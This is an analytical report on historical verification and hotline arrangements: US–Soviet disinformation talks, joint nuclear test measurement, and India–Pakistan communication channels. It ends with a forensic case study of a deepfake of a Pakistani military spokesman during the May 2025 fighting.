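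Selvage points out that before the KGB took up the claim, some gay Americans had already accused their government of making the AIDS virus, partly out of anger at its slow response to the epidemic. The KGB added the claim that the virus came from the army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and American conspiracy theorists then began to cite texts that the KGB had promoted.

### Face to face, 1986 to 1988

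Charles Wick, the director of USIA and a close friend of Reagan's, took up the subject with Soviet media chiefs. *The forgotten process* (Cull, 2021) traces their meetings from January 1986, when Wick and the Communist Party's information chief, Leonid Zamyatin, spoke of a truce in the "war of words". That October, during the Reykjavik summit, Wick met the head of Soviet propaganda, Alexander Yakovlev, who complained about American broadcasts on splits within the Soviet leadership. Yakovlev claimed that the Nazis had exploited such splits in the 1930s, and that their forged documents had driven Stalin to turn on his own people in the purges.

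The Americans increased the pressure in April 1987, when the US surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, told a visiting Soviet delegation that the two countries could not work together on AIDS research while the campaign continued. On 5 June Wick met Valentin Falin, the head of Novosti, in Moscow. Novosti was circulating a claim that the United States had developed an "ethnic weapon" that killed black people and spared whites. Falin defended the claim, according to Cull, as consistent with how Americans had treated Native Americans and Japanese Americans, and Wick walked out.

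Wick did not mention a walkout in his own memorandum of 15 July, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Active Measures*. He called the exchange with Falin the only discordant note in his meetings with top Soviet officials. He also proposed that, until the disinformation stopped, the United States suspend other scientific exchanges that the Soviets valued. Secretary of State George Shultz refused, because the exchanges served American interests and were not a favour to Moscow, but he kept the ban on joint AIDS research. Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, thought the ban might give Washington some leverage, since Soviet scientists were increasingly worried about the disease.

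In August the working group finished a report on Soviet disinformation, the US Department of State's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987). Its cover reproduced a cartoon from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about the Pentagon and the AIDS virus. Few people read the report until Shultz met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Moscow that October. Gorbachev pulled out a copy, which Shultz later described as "all marked up", and complained about its contents. According to Atlas, who covered the talks for the *Chicago Tribune*, Shultz had not yet seen the report. Shultz still declined to apologise.

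The Soviet position changed within weeks. In early November two Soviet scientists challenged the AIDS story in the government newspaper *Izvestia*. At a lunch in Washington in December, Wick showed Gorbachev evidence that the disinformation was continuing. Gorbachev was irritated but promised "No more lying, no more disinformation" and proposed regular talks on information. The same month, the deputy chairman of Soviet state broadcasting conceded that Radio Moscow had been wrong to call AIDS man-made.

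The first formal round followed in Washington in early 1988 (Cull gives both February and April). The second opened in Moscow on 26 September, and Wick and Falin again led the two sides. Pomar, an American broadcasting official who attended, recalled in the *Foreign Service Journal* in 2023 that Wick raised AIDS and the ethnic weapon in his opening remarks and the Soviet delegates vigorously denied everything. Later in the session, Leonid Dobrokhotov, a Central Committee propaganda official, admitted that Soviet scientists had rejected the AIDS claim long before. A Foreign Ministry official conceded that his department had sometimes issued "incorrect information".

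### A standing procedure for complaints

The September 1988 round produced a kind of incident channel, limited to false stories. Cull describes a proposal, modelled on the hotline, that would let each embassy alert the other government when it spotted a false statement in the media, so that an authoritative correction could follow quickly. Schoen and Lamb add that the two sides agreed to meet in person about such complaints, and that in November USIA and the Soviets arranged to send them by fax.

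The best evidence that the talks worked comes from the third round, in Washington in February 1990. By then the delegates regarded disinformation as a minor problem, and Cull concludes that both sides had apparently kept a promise to print corrections.

The procedure suited the media of 1988. Moscow controlled its newspapers and could order them to run a correction. Washington could not do that, as Wick had explained when Zamyatin complained to him about films like *Rambo*. A deepfake on social media would be even harder to correct, because neither government may have any influence over the accounts that spread it. Governments could still use the private part of the arrangement, in which each tells the other that a story is false and asks for an answer.

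According to the United States Information Agency's *Soviet Active Measures in the "Post-Cold War" Era* (1992), crude anti-American disinformation fell markedly between 1988 and 1991 but never stopped, and it partly revived in 1990 and 1991. By mid-1991 the KGB was again promoting a tale that Americans were trading in children's body parts. Soviet officials also tried subtler themes. A KGB defector told the US agency that they had deliberately encouraged Western fears that a breakup of the Soviet Union would produce aggressive new republics with uncontrolled nuclear weapons.

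A promise from Moscow also did not bind its allies. The Stasi claimed to have secretly helped pay for a documentary featuring the Segals, which West German television showed in 1989 and British television in 1990. The film's creators strongly deny any Stasi involvement.

### Why Moscow retreated

The formal talks began after the Soviet retreat on AIDS, so they cannot explain it. Earlier private protests had achieved little. American diplomats objected in February 1987 to a story blaming the CIA for the 1978 mass suicide at Jonestown in Guyana, and Koop and Wick complained in April and June. In mid-July Wick still saw no decrease in disinformation.

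The ban on joint AIDS research is a more likely cause, and Cull gives it some of the credit. But Koop announced it in April, and a Soviet youth newspaper was still running the story on 3 June. The ban may have worked more slowly, by giving Soviet scientists a reason to press their own government. The two scientists who wrote in *Izvestia* said they had protested against the articles earlier. The broader threat to scientific exchanges could not have had much effect, because Shultz never let Wick make it.

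Schoen and Lamb attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to public exposure. Gorbachev himself brought the report to the meeting, the retreat began soon afterwards, and Soviet officials then tried to keep the dispute out of the press and in private talks. Selvage also thinks years of exposure discredited the Soviet propaganda agencies and put pressure on Moscow. However, Schoen and Lamb's study of the working group relied heavily on interviews with its members, who had reason to think well of it. Schoen and Lamb concede that Gorbachev might have reached the same conclusion without the group's report. No one outside Russia can check this, because the KGB's foreign intelligence archive has never been open to researchers.

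Public exposure was probably the strongest of these pressures, but mostly because Gorbachev was the Soviet leader at the time. He was about to sign a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles, and evidence that his officials were lying about the United States made it harder for Americans to trust him. A leader who cared less about Western opinion could have ignored the report, as his predecessors had ignored the group's earlier work. It also took the group six years to get this far. In a crisis, a public accusation of forgery could easily make it harder for the other side to back down.

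A more basic difference between these quarrels and a disputed recording is that the KGB knew the AIDS story it had promoted was false. American officials were therefore trying to change Soviet conduct, and the KGB would have learned nothing new from evidence about the virus. By contrast, a government that hears a faked recording of an enemy general giving an order, perhaps made by a third party, may not know whether it is real. The two superpowers also had a dispute of that kind, about the size of underground explosions.

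### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years neither side ratified it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Its evidence came from distant seismic stations, and the Soviets disputed the method.

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with the formula m = a + b log Y, where m is the magnitude of the seismic waves, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants found by experiment. The constant a depends on the rock. Waves travel more efficiently through the old, hard rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan than through the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada constant to a Soviet test would overestimate the yield.

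The error can be large. If b is 0.75 and the analyst's value for a is too low by 0.3, he overestimates log Y by 0.3 divided by 0.75, or 0.4, which multiplies the estimated yield by about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 375. Both governments could read the same seismogram correctly and still disagree about whether the Soviets had cheated.

The Americans wanted to measure closer to the bomb, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface track how quickly it shortens by timing electrical pulses that bounce back from the crushed end. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, which did not require American equipment beside their weapons.

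American and Soviet negotiators began talks on nuclear testing in November 1987, and in January 1988 experts from each country visited the other's test site. The two governments then agreed to test ways of measuring explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 the Americans exploded a device in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it with their own equipment. On 14 September the Soviets exploded one at Semipalatinsk, and American scientists measured it with theirs. Both sides also recorded the explosions at their seismic stations, so they could compare on-site and seismic measurements of the same explosions.

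The experiment gave both sides measurements at Semipalatinsk that they had seen each other make and could use to calibrate the seismic formula. It did not settle whether any earlier Soviet test had been too large. In June 1990 they signed a protocol that allowed each side to use cables to measure the other's larger tests and to use seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

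The protocol also guarded against spying. A cable that close to a bomb might pick up signals about its design, so the host could fit devices that blocked them. This limited what each side learned to little more than the one number it needed.

### Watching the same screens

A decade later the two militaries worked together on a different kind of doubtful evidence. Many old computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that some would fail on 1 January 2000. A missile warning system that went blank or falsely showed an attack could have frightened either side.

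The two defence ministries agreed in September 1999 to set up the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at an air force base in Colorado Springs. Russia had suspended its cooperation on the Year 2000 computer problem that spring in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which left little time to prepare. From late December until mid-January, about twenty Russian officers took turns on duty beside Americans. They watched processed data from American warning sensors and had a direct line to Moscow.

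The date change caused no false alarm, but on New Year's Eve the sensors did detect launches of short-range missiles that Russian forces had fired in the war in Chechnya. Because Moscow knew about these launches, the Russian officers had a chance to see that the American data on them was correct. But the Americans controlled the display, so a Russian commander who suspected a trick could still have wondered what they had filtered out.

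The Joint Data Exchange Center would have gone further, with both countries supplying data. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the idea in 1998, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to build it in Moscow. American and Russian officers were to work there around the clock, using missile launch data from both countries' warning systems. If one system showed a launch that the other did not, the officers could have asked each other about it in person. The center was meant to explain events like the 1995 launch of a Norwegian research rocket, which alarmed the Russian command.

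The centre never opened. The two governments argued for years over taxes on the American equipment and liability for accidents. They were also quarrelling over missile defence, and neither president pushed hard enough to settle the legal disputes. The temporary centre in Colorado had avoided most of these problems because it ran for only a few weeks, on an American base, with a deadline that nobody could postpone.

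### Agreeing on the instrument first

In 1988 the US and Soviet governments did not have to take each other's word for the size of an explosion. They agreed on what to measure and watched each other install the equipment before comparing results. Agreeing on the method first matters because once a result is known, the side that dislikes it has a strong reason to attack the method.

Experts from both countries would check a disputed recording with a set of forensic tests. They would choose the software in peacetime and try it on genuine and faked recordings, with each side submitting some without telling the other which were which. This would give them an error rate they had measured together, much as the Semipalatinsk explosion gave them a shared calibration. They would also have to agree beforehand on how to handle unclear results, which may be common given the weaknesses of detectors. Commanders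 would be reluctant to hand over clean samples of their voices, since a rival could use them to make a better fake. The blocked signals of 1990 suggest that the host country could instead run the agreed software on its own samples while the other side's experts watch.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a forger who learns which tests the two governments use will try to beat them, whereas the rock under Semipalatinsk did not change in response to the cable measurements. The experts would have to keep renewing the tests and could not rely on one calibration for long.

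The more obvious objection is that such arrangements take too long. The Joint Verification Experiment took about ten months from the first negotiations to the second explosion, and the centre in Colorado opened more than three months after the agreement. A recording can spread around the world in hours, and a South Asian crisis might be over in days.

But most of those months went into negotiation, travel and construction, and the cable recorded the shock in a fraction of a second. If two rivals had finished such preparation beforehand, running an agreed test on a clip might take an hour or less, which would be fast enough for the period before any launch. The Moscow centre failed during preparation, over mundane matters such as customs and liability, and India and Pakistan or the United States and China would find these no easier to settle.

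Both successful checks also covered events with known dates, the planned bomb explosions and the start of the year 2000. A forgery could appear at any time, so a joint check of recordings would need trained people on duty all year. The Moscow plan included year-round staffing, but the two governments never managed to carry out that part.

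## The historical record: India–Pakistan hotlines and notification agreements

The Indian and Pakistani armies keep a telephone line open day and night between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), the generals who plan and run each army's operations. The two countries never planned anything like the joint warning centre that Washington and Moscow tried to build. Since 1988, however, they have signed agreements that oblige them to tell each other about nuclear sites, military exercises, missile tests and nuclear accidents. The latest of these agreements dates from 2007, and none mentions fabricated content.

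### The Tuesday call

The two governments agreed in 1990 to re-establish the DGMO hotline, according to Mehmood's *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (2024). The DGMOs speak every Tuesday at 10 a.m., or the next day if Tuesday is a public holiday in either country. The calls continued during the 1999 Kargil war, when Indian troops fought Pakistani forces who had crossed the ceasefire line in Kashmir. India's army chief at the time later wrote that the calls gave him a useful picture of Pakistani thinking, and that the two sides then used them to coordinate the Pakistani withdrawal.

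According to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*, which quotes several former Indian officers, much of what the DGMOs discuss is shooting across the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir. After Kargil, Pakistan's DGMO asked about missing soldiers, and his Indian counterpart told him where the dead lay and which men India was holding prisoner. In 2013, after their prime ministers had agreed that the DGMOs should meet, Pakistan's DGMO used the hotline to invite his Indian counterpart to the border for the first such meeting in 14 years. IANS's *India, Pakistan DGMOs talk on hotline for border calmness restoration* notes that the DGMOs also concluded the 2021 ceasefire on the Line of Control. By May 2025 the two armies were firing across it again.

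Anil Bhatt, a former Indian Director General of Military Operations (DGMO), calls the DGMO hotline system "not defined in books, but effective in practice". The American–Russian line in Syria also lacked shared rules, and there a message was misread and a battle followed. The DGMO line has probably done better because the same two offices talk every week, so each can tell an ordinary complaint from an unusual one.

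The Director General of Military Operations (DGMO) can answer questions about troops and artillery better than a diplomat can, because he commands the staff who move them. He would be much less useful in a dispute over a faked nuclear order. In Pakistan a separate organisation, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear planning, so the DGMO would have to ask its officers before he could deny the order. The rival would also have reason to doubt reassurance from the general who plans attacks against it.

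The regular calls are spoken, unlike the messages on the original Washington–Moscow hotline. Two officers who talk every week would probably notice a crude impostor but perhaps not a good voice clone. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) urges both governments to encrypt their hotlines, which suggests the existing protection is weak.

### The foreign secretaries' hotline

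In 2004 the two countries agreed on a second hotline, between their foreign secretaries, the most senior career diplomats. The Tribune's *India, Pak okay pact on ballistic missiles* (2004) describes the hotline's purpose as preventing misunderstandings and reducing risks "relevant to nuclear issues". Officials expected it to open in January 2005, but that August they were still promising to set it up by September, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005).

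In principle, the foreign secretaries' hotline is the better place to dispute a faked nuclear alert, since a foreign secretary can speak for the whole government and the line exists for nuclear questions. But the foreign secretaries have no weekly call, and the Stimson Center found no sign that they had used the line in any crisis. A call would therefore be unusual, and the other side would have to guess what the call itself meant.

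### The ban on attacking nuclear sites

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb its enrichment plants. In December 1985 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their governments turned the promise into a short agreement, signed on 31 December 1988 in the presence of Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, who had taken power after Zia.

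The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, forbids any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. Each side must send the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and again whenever anything changes. The agreement took effect in January 1991 and has no end date.

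Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement. India thought it redundant, given the yearly lists, and feared that Pakistan would use it to introduce mutual inspections. The Pakistani negotiators dropped the demand in June 1988. As a result, the two countries hold no meetings under the agreement where one could ask the other about a suspicious report.

The governments have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992, including during the military standoff of 2001–02. In 2014 the analyst Manpreet Sethi, quoted by the Stimson Center, called the agreement the "only Indo-Pak agreement not yet violated". In April 2025 gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India then suspended the treaty that shares the waters of the Indus, and Pakistan claimed a right to hold all its bilateral agreements with India in abeyance,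 according to ThePrint. The two countries fought in May. Their foreign ministries still gave the lists to each other's diplomats simultaneously on 1 January 2026, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) describes this as the 35th consecutive exchange.

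Critics call the exchange symbolic, since the lists are probably incomplete and satellites can find most of the sites anyway. Mehmood replies that when other channels have stopped, handing over a list is itself a subtle message. He is right that a missing list would alarm the other side. But a government planning an attack could still deliver its list on time, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either side intends.

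### Exercises, airspace and ships

In April 1991 the foreign secretaries signed two more agreements. One requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major military exercises, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). It also requires warships to keep three nautical miles apart. India still relies on this agreement, and in September 2026 it protested that a Pakistani warship had breached Article 10 by closing in at high speed on an Indian warship in the north Arabian Sea and colliding with it.

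The other 1991 agreement deals with airspace violations. If one side violates the other's airspace by mistake, it must investigate promptly and inform the other air force of the results "without delay, through diplomatic channels". Because the duty is to report what the investigation finds, a government that wanted more time could say it was still investigating. Neither government seems to have withdrawn from this agreement, although Pakistan's claim of April 2025 would cover it too.

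### Lahore and the notice of missile tests

Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum at Lahore. According to the text held by PA-X, a database of peace agreements, they agreed to consult on nuclear doctrine, give notice of ballistic missile tests, keep their moratoriums on nuclear testing and conclude an agreement on incidents at sea. They also agreed to review the hotline between their directors general of military operations, along with other communication links, to make them "fail-safe and secure".

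The memorandum's third clause comes closest to covering a fabricated recording. Each side promises to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained incident" that could create a risk of nuclear war, and to adopt measures that make such incidents harder to misinterpret. A faked order to ready nuclear weapons might count as an unexplained incident, as it might under the American–Soviet agreement of 1971. But the memorandum left the details to experts, who were to finish by the middle of 1999, and by then the two armies were fighting at Kargil. The memorandum has no end date, and both later nuclear agreements cite it, but it remains mainly a list of intentions. The two countries never concluded the agreement on incidents at sea that it called for.

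The promise on missile tests became a binding agreement on 3 October 2005. The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires a country that plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile, from land or sea, to choose a five-day window and notify the other at least three days before it opens. The testing country must also issue the usual warnings to aircraft and ships. The launch site and flight path must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, and the impact area must be at least 75 kilometres away. The two countries notify each other through their foreign offices and high commissions and keep the notices confidential.

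The notification form is one paragraph with blanks for the two governments' names and the first and last days of the launch window. It states that the launch site and flight path comply with the distance rules, but not which missile will be launched or from where. This is enough because the other side can determine those details by radar.

The agreement renews automatically every five years unless one side decides otherwise, according to the copy held by PA-X. The latest renewal was due in October 2025, five months after the fighting. Neither government appears to have stopped the renewal, so the agreement should still be in force.

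The India–Pakistan missile notification pact covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles or surface-to-air missiles, two of which India tested on the day of the signing. A Pakistani diplomat told Arms Control Today that the limits reflected reservations on both sides (*India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*). The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* explains that negotiators at the time regarded ballistic missiles as the main carriers of nuclear warheads. Both countries have since built cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads too.

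Compliance has also been uneven. The Stimson Center's 2024 paper reports that India gave no notice of a submarine-launched test in 2016, and that both countries have failed to announce tests of short-range missiles. The agreement calls for yearly consultations that might have resolved these lapses, but the two governments had held no expert talks on nuclear matters for more than a decade. The paper also notes one encouraging change. During the 2001–02 standoff, Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession as a warning to India, but neither country tested after the 2008 Mumbai attacks or in the 2019 crisis. The paper sensibly does not credit the agreement for this.

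### The 2007 agreement on accidents

The last agreement in the series, the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, looks as if it should help with a false nuclear alarm. Under the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, each country must immediately notify the other of an accident involving its own nuclear weapons that could spread fallout or start a nuclear war. It must also act to reduce the chance of misinterpretation. Article 4 names both hotlines, the DGMOs' and the foreign secretaries', for sending or requesting urgent information.

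The Lahore memorandum required each country to notify the other of accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents. The 2007 agreement dropped the last two categories, which were the most useful for synthetic media, and covers only "any accident relating to nuclear weapons" under a country's own control. A faked recording of a general's voice is not such an accident, so the agreement does not require the general's government to say anything about it. The other government could still ask over the hotline, arguing that it needed to know whether an accident had happened, but the text sets no deadline for a reply.

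It is unclear whether the agreement is still in force. It runs for five years at a time and continues only if both sides agree. India and Pakistan extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, which carried it to February 2022 (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement*, 2017). Neither government seems to have announced an extension since, but the Stimson Center still listed it among the existing measures in 2024, so the two governments may have renewed it without announcing it.

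### A missile lands in Pakistan, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, India fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan by mistake. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50 p.m. local time. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan learned of it from its own air defence radar. The next day, Pakistan's military spokesman told the press about a "high-speed flying object" from India (Asia News Network, 2022), and Pakistan lodged a protest.

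India's defence ministry confirmed the accident in a short statement on 11 March, about 48 hours after the launch. War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* cites several press accounts indicating that nobody in India had used the army hotline to tell Pakistan. The foreign secretary did not use his line either.

When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, none of the nuclear agreements clearly required it to notify Pakistan. The 2005 agreement covers only tests of ballistic missiles, and this was neither a test nor a ballistic missile. The 2007 agreement covers nuclear weapons, which the missile was not carrying, and may have expired two weeks earlier. India does seem to have broken the 1991 agreement on airspace violations, though it could have said that it was still investigating.

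Nobody outside the Indian government knows why it stayed silent. War on the Rocks suggests that officials may have hoped Pakistan would not find the debris, or may not have known where the missile had come down. India's defence minister told parliament that "it was later learnt" that it had landed in Pakistan, but did not say how much later. Either explanation weakens the case for relying on hotlines to settle disputes about fakes, because India had a working line and a true explanation that would have calmed Pakistan, yet took two days to give it.

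Sources disagree about how dangerous those two days were. The Atlantic Council says that Pakistan nearly retaliated and that full-scale war was only "a hair's width" away. War on the Rocks more cautiously cites press reports that Pakistan considered a strike, and perhaps prepared one, until officials examined the crash site and found little damage. According to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*, a lawyer for the Indian government later told a Delhi court that the accident could have led to war, but he was defending the dismissal of an officer and had reason to stress how serious it was. The War on the Rocks account seems likelier. The same accident during the crisis of 2019 might have ended differently.

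India had said nothing yet, so Pakistan took reassurance from the wreckage, which its own experts could inspect. India's later explanation was not very convincing. It first blamed routine maintenance, then maintenance and inspection, while a large Indian newspaper reported a simulation exercise that had gone wrong.

On 12 March 2022, Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad and demanded a joint probe into the missile India said it had fired accidentally. Pakistan considered an internal inquiry "not sufficient", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile* (2022). India investigated alone and in August dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedure, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Pakistan refused to regard the matter as closed and repeated its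 demand, according to Dawn's *FO rejects India's 'purported closure' of inquiry into missile accidentally fired* (2022). No agreement gave Pakistan a right to take part in the inquiry, and India is unlikely to have wanted Pakistani officers studying how it launches a BrahMos.

### The hotline in May 2025

India attacked what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. According to The Week's *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request* (2025), India's foreign minister later told members of parliament that the Indian DGMO informed Pakistan of the strikes only after they were over. By this account, India used the hotline on the first day to explain a real attack, much as Johnson used one in 1967 to tell Kosygin that his aircraft were on a rescue mission. Kosygin did not object, but Pakistan had just been bombed, and the explanation did not prevent three more days of fighting.

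The record of the next days is patchy. The journalist Sushant Singh, writing in Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026), mentions reported disruptions to the DGMO hotline "at critical moments", but gives no times or causes. He also describes an incident in which a timely call might have mattered. An Indian drone looking for radars at Pakistan's Sargodha airbase ran out of endurance and hit a hill in an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear forces. Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, disclosed this in August 2026 and said it was unintended. The 1988 agreement forbids only attacks "aimed at" nuclear sites, so an accident would not breach it. But Pakistani officers had to interpret the explosion while other Indian weapons were still landing, without being able to see what the drone had been aimed at.

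Pakistan's DGMO asked for an end to the fighting on 10 May. Chauhan says Pakistan asked because it believed its own strikes had worked, and that India, which had planned further waves of attacks, kept it waiting (Hindustan Times, *Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting*, 2026). This is one side's account, and a general has good reason to present a ceasefire as the enemy's request. If it is right, the message got through and India chose not to answer at once.

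The decisive call began at 3:35 p.m. Indian time. The two DGMOs worked out the time and wording of an understanding to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m. Violations followed within hours. India sent a hotline message threatening a "fierce and punitive" response to further violations, and the firing stopped. Published accounts of the DGMOs' conversations cover the ceasefire but do not mention the faked clip of a Pakistani commander that circulated that day.

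The two governments disagree about how much the call achieved by itself. President Trump announced the ceasefire, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the two sides would start talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. India replied that the DGMOs had settled the matter directly and that there was no decision to hold any other talks, as Dawn reported. Indian officials repeated this on 29 May but acknowledged that they had been in touch with American leaders throughout, according to The Tribune's *Cessation of hostilities decided through contact between India and Pakistan DGMOs*. Generals do not end a war without political permission, so the leaders on both sides had presumably decided to stop before the call. The hotline let two officers agree on the time and wording of the ceasefire, and then deal with the violations.

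### Little talk since

The DGMOs spoke again on 12 May and agreed to consider withdrawing troops from forward areas. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the senate that they had also spoken on 14 May and extended the truce to 18 May, according to Daily Excelsior's *DGMOs of Pak, India talked over hotline to discuss ceasefire* (2025). India did not respond to his account, but its army announced the same day that the two sides would pursue confidence-building measures to lower alert levels. Oneindia's *India, Pakistan DGMOs Agree To Confidence-Building Measures Despite Reports Of Ceasefire Violations* (2025) adds that India would talk only at DGMO level and would not discuss Kashmir or the suspended water treaty.

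The wider dialogue had not recovered by the autumn of 2026. Former officials and experts still met occasionally in informal Track II talks, where nobody represents a government, but Murtaza Shibli argued in the Kashmir Times that these ad hoc meetings were no longer enough. In early October India and Pakistan summoned each other's top diplomats over a border incident, according to CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026). Pakistan said Indian forces had killed two unarmed civilians, and India said the people involved had crossed the border illegally.

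A dispute from the same week shows how the two countries now contest facts. India claimed to have killed a Pakistani special forces soldier. Radio Pakistan's *DG ISPR debunks Indian claim of killing Pakistani SSG officer* (2026) reports that Pakistan's military spokesman then presented the man, retired and alive, at a news conference. The evidence was excellent, but presenting it in public this way could only embarrass India.

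### Why some exchanges survive

The India–Pakistan exchanges that last may do so because they are narrow, which keeps them out of politics. The DGMO hotline deals with practical matters between two professionals, and after May 2025 it was the only level at which India was willing to talk. The yearly lists are also extremely narrow. Although the hotline is military, being military cannot be what keeps the exchanges going, because diplomats deliver both the lists and the notices of missile tests.

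A less comforting reading is that the channels fall silent when the two countries need them most. The record of the foreign secretaries' hotline supports this, as do the reported disruptions of May 2025 and the two days of silence in March 2022, which came in peacetime while the equipment was working. However, the DGMOs talked during the Kargil conflict, and their call on 10 May 2025 set the terms of a ceasefire. The claim that their line has survived every conflict comes largely from officers who ran it, and it could be true even if there were long gaps between the scheduled calls.

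Both readings are partly right, and the difference between scheduled and unscheduled messages explains most of the cases. The exchange of lists on 1 January and the Tuesday morning telephone call happen by default, and the other side would notice if an official decided to skip one. Someone has to initiate an unscheduled message, usually with permission from above, when the facts may be unclear and any call could look like weakness or an admission of guilt. In 2022 these obstacles were apparently enough to keep India quiet about an accident that it could truthfully explain.

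A DGMO would usually have to make an unscheduled call to deny a faked recording, because nobody knows when a fake will appear. If the clip surfaced shortly before a Tuesday, he could raise it in the regular call that day.

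## Case reports: the May 2025 India–Pakistan fighting and impersonated leaders

No published account of the May 2025 fighting shows either government telling the other, through the DGMO hotline or any other official channel, that a recording was fake. Fact-checkers and newspapers in both countries publicly corrected the fakes, often a day late. Impostors have also telephoned officials directly, and one such call in 2008 apparently led Pakistan to put its air force on alert.

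### The spokesman who admitted losing two jets

The best-documented deepfake of the fighting lasts one minute and 37 seconds. In it, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, who heads the Pakistani military's media office, seems to address a press conference in a mixture of English and Urdu. The fake Chaudhry regrets to confirm that Pakistan has lost two JF-17 fighters, offers prayers for the families of the dead and urges India to choose dialogue.

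On Thursday 8 May, the day after India's first strikes, Chaudhry held a genuine news conference and said that Pakistan had shot down 25 Indian drones. The fake began to spread afterwards, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025). That same day, the television channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip, and the *Times of India* reported in a headline that Pakistan had admitted the losses. *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* published similar stories, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*. The *Times of India* later rewrote its headline and text, though the old headline remains in the story's web address. The others took their reports down. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, found that the Indian news outlet Sudarshan News also shared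 the clip.

Within hours, on 8 May, an X account that follows military news said the clip seemed to be altered with AI, and The Express Tribune reported that Chaudhry had not made the statement. Chatterjee published the first detailed forensic account on the Indian fact-checking site BOOM at 1:15 p.m. Indian time on 9 May. *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* (Alam, 2025) appeared on another Indian site at 5 p.m. Nobody recorded exactly when the clip first appeared, but BOOM's analysis came at least 13 hours later, and probably within a day.

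BOOM and Alt News both traced the footage to a press conference that Chaudhry gave on 27 December 2024 by searching for earlier copies of the images. Alt News found the same journalists in the audience of both videos, sitting in the same order and wearing the same clothes. The forger had kept the video, replaced the voice and adjusted the lips. One detector rated the audio 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated and the video only 3 per cent. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at Berkeley, told BOOM that the voice was synthetic and did not match the mouth movements. Alam ran the audio through seven classifiers, and five indicated synthetic speech, so a government that wanted to prolong the dispute could have cited the other two.

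Pakistani fact-checkers used simpler methods. Soch Fact Check (2025) noted that no channel, including the state broadcaster, had shown such a briefing, and that the voice did not sound like Chaudhry's. Nighat Dad, founder of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, thought the deepfake was one of the most convincing she had seen. In *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* (Hogan, 2025), she said that only the dialect of Urdu and some typically Indian mispronunciations gave it away.

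The fact-checkers agreed that the clip was fake but disagreed about how it was made. The Express Tribune thought the forger had spliced fabricated material into that Thursday's news conference, whereas BOOM and Alt News traced the footage to December. The December match is much stronger evidence. Such a mistake does little harm in a newspaper, but if a government sent its rival a correct denial with a wrong explanation, the rival would have a reason to doubt both.

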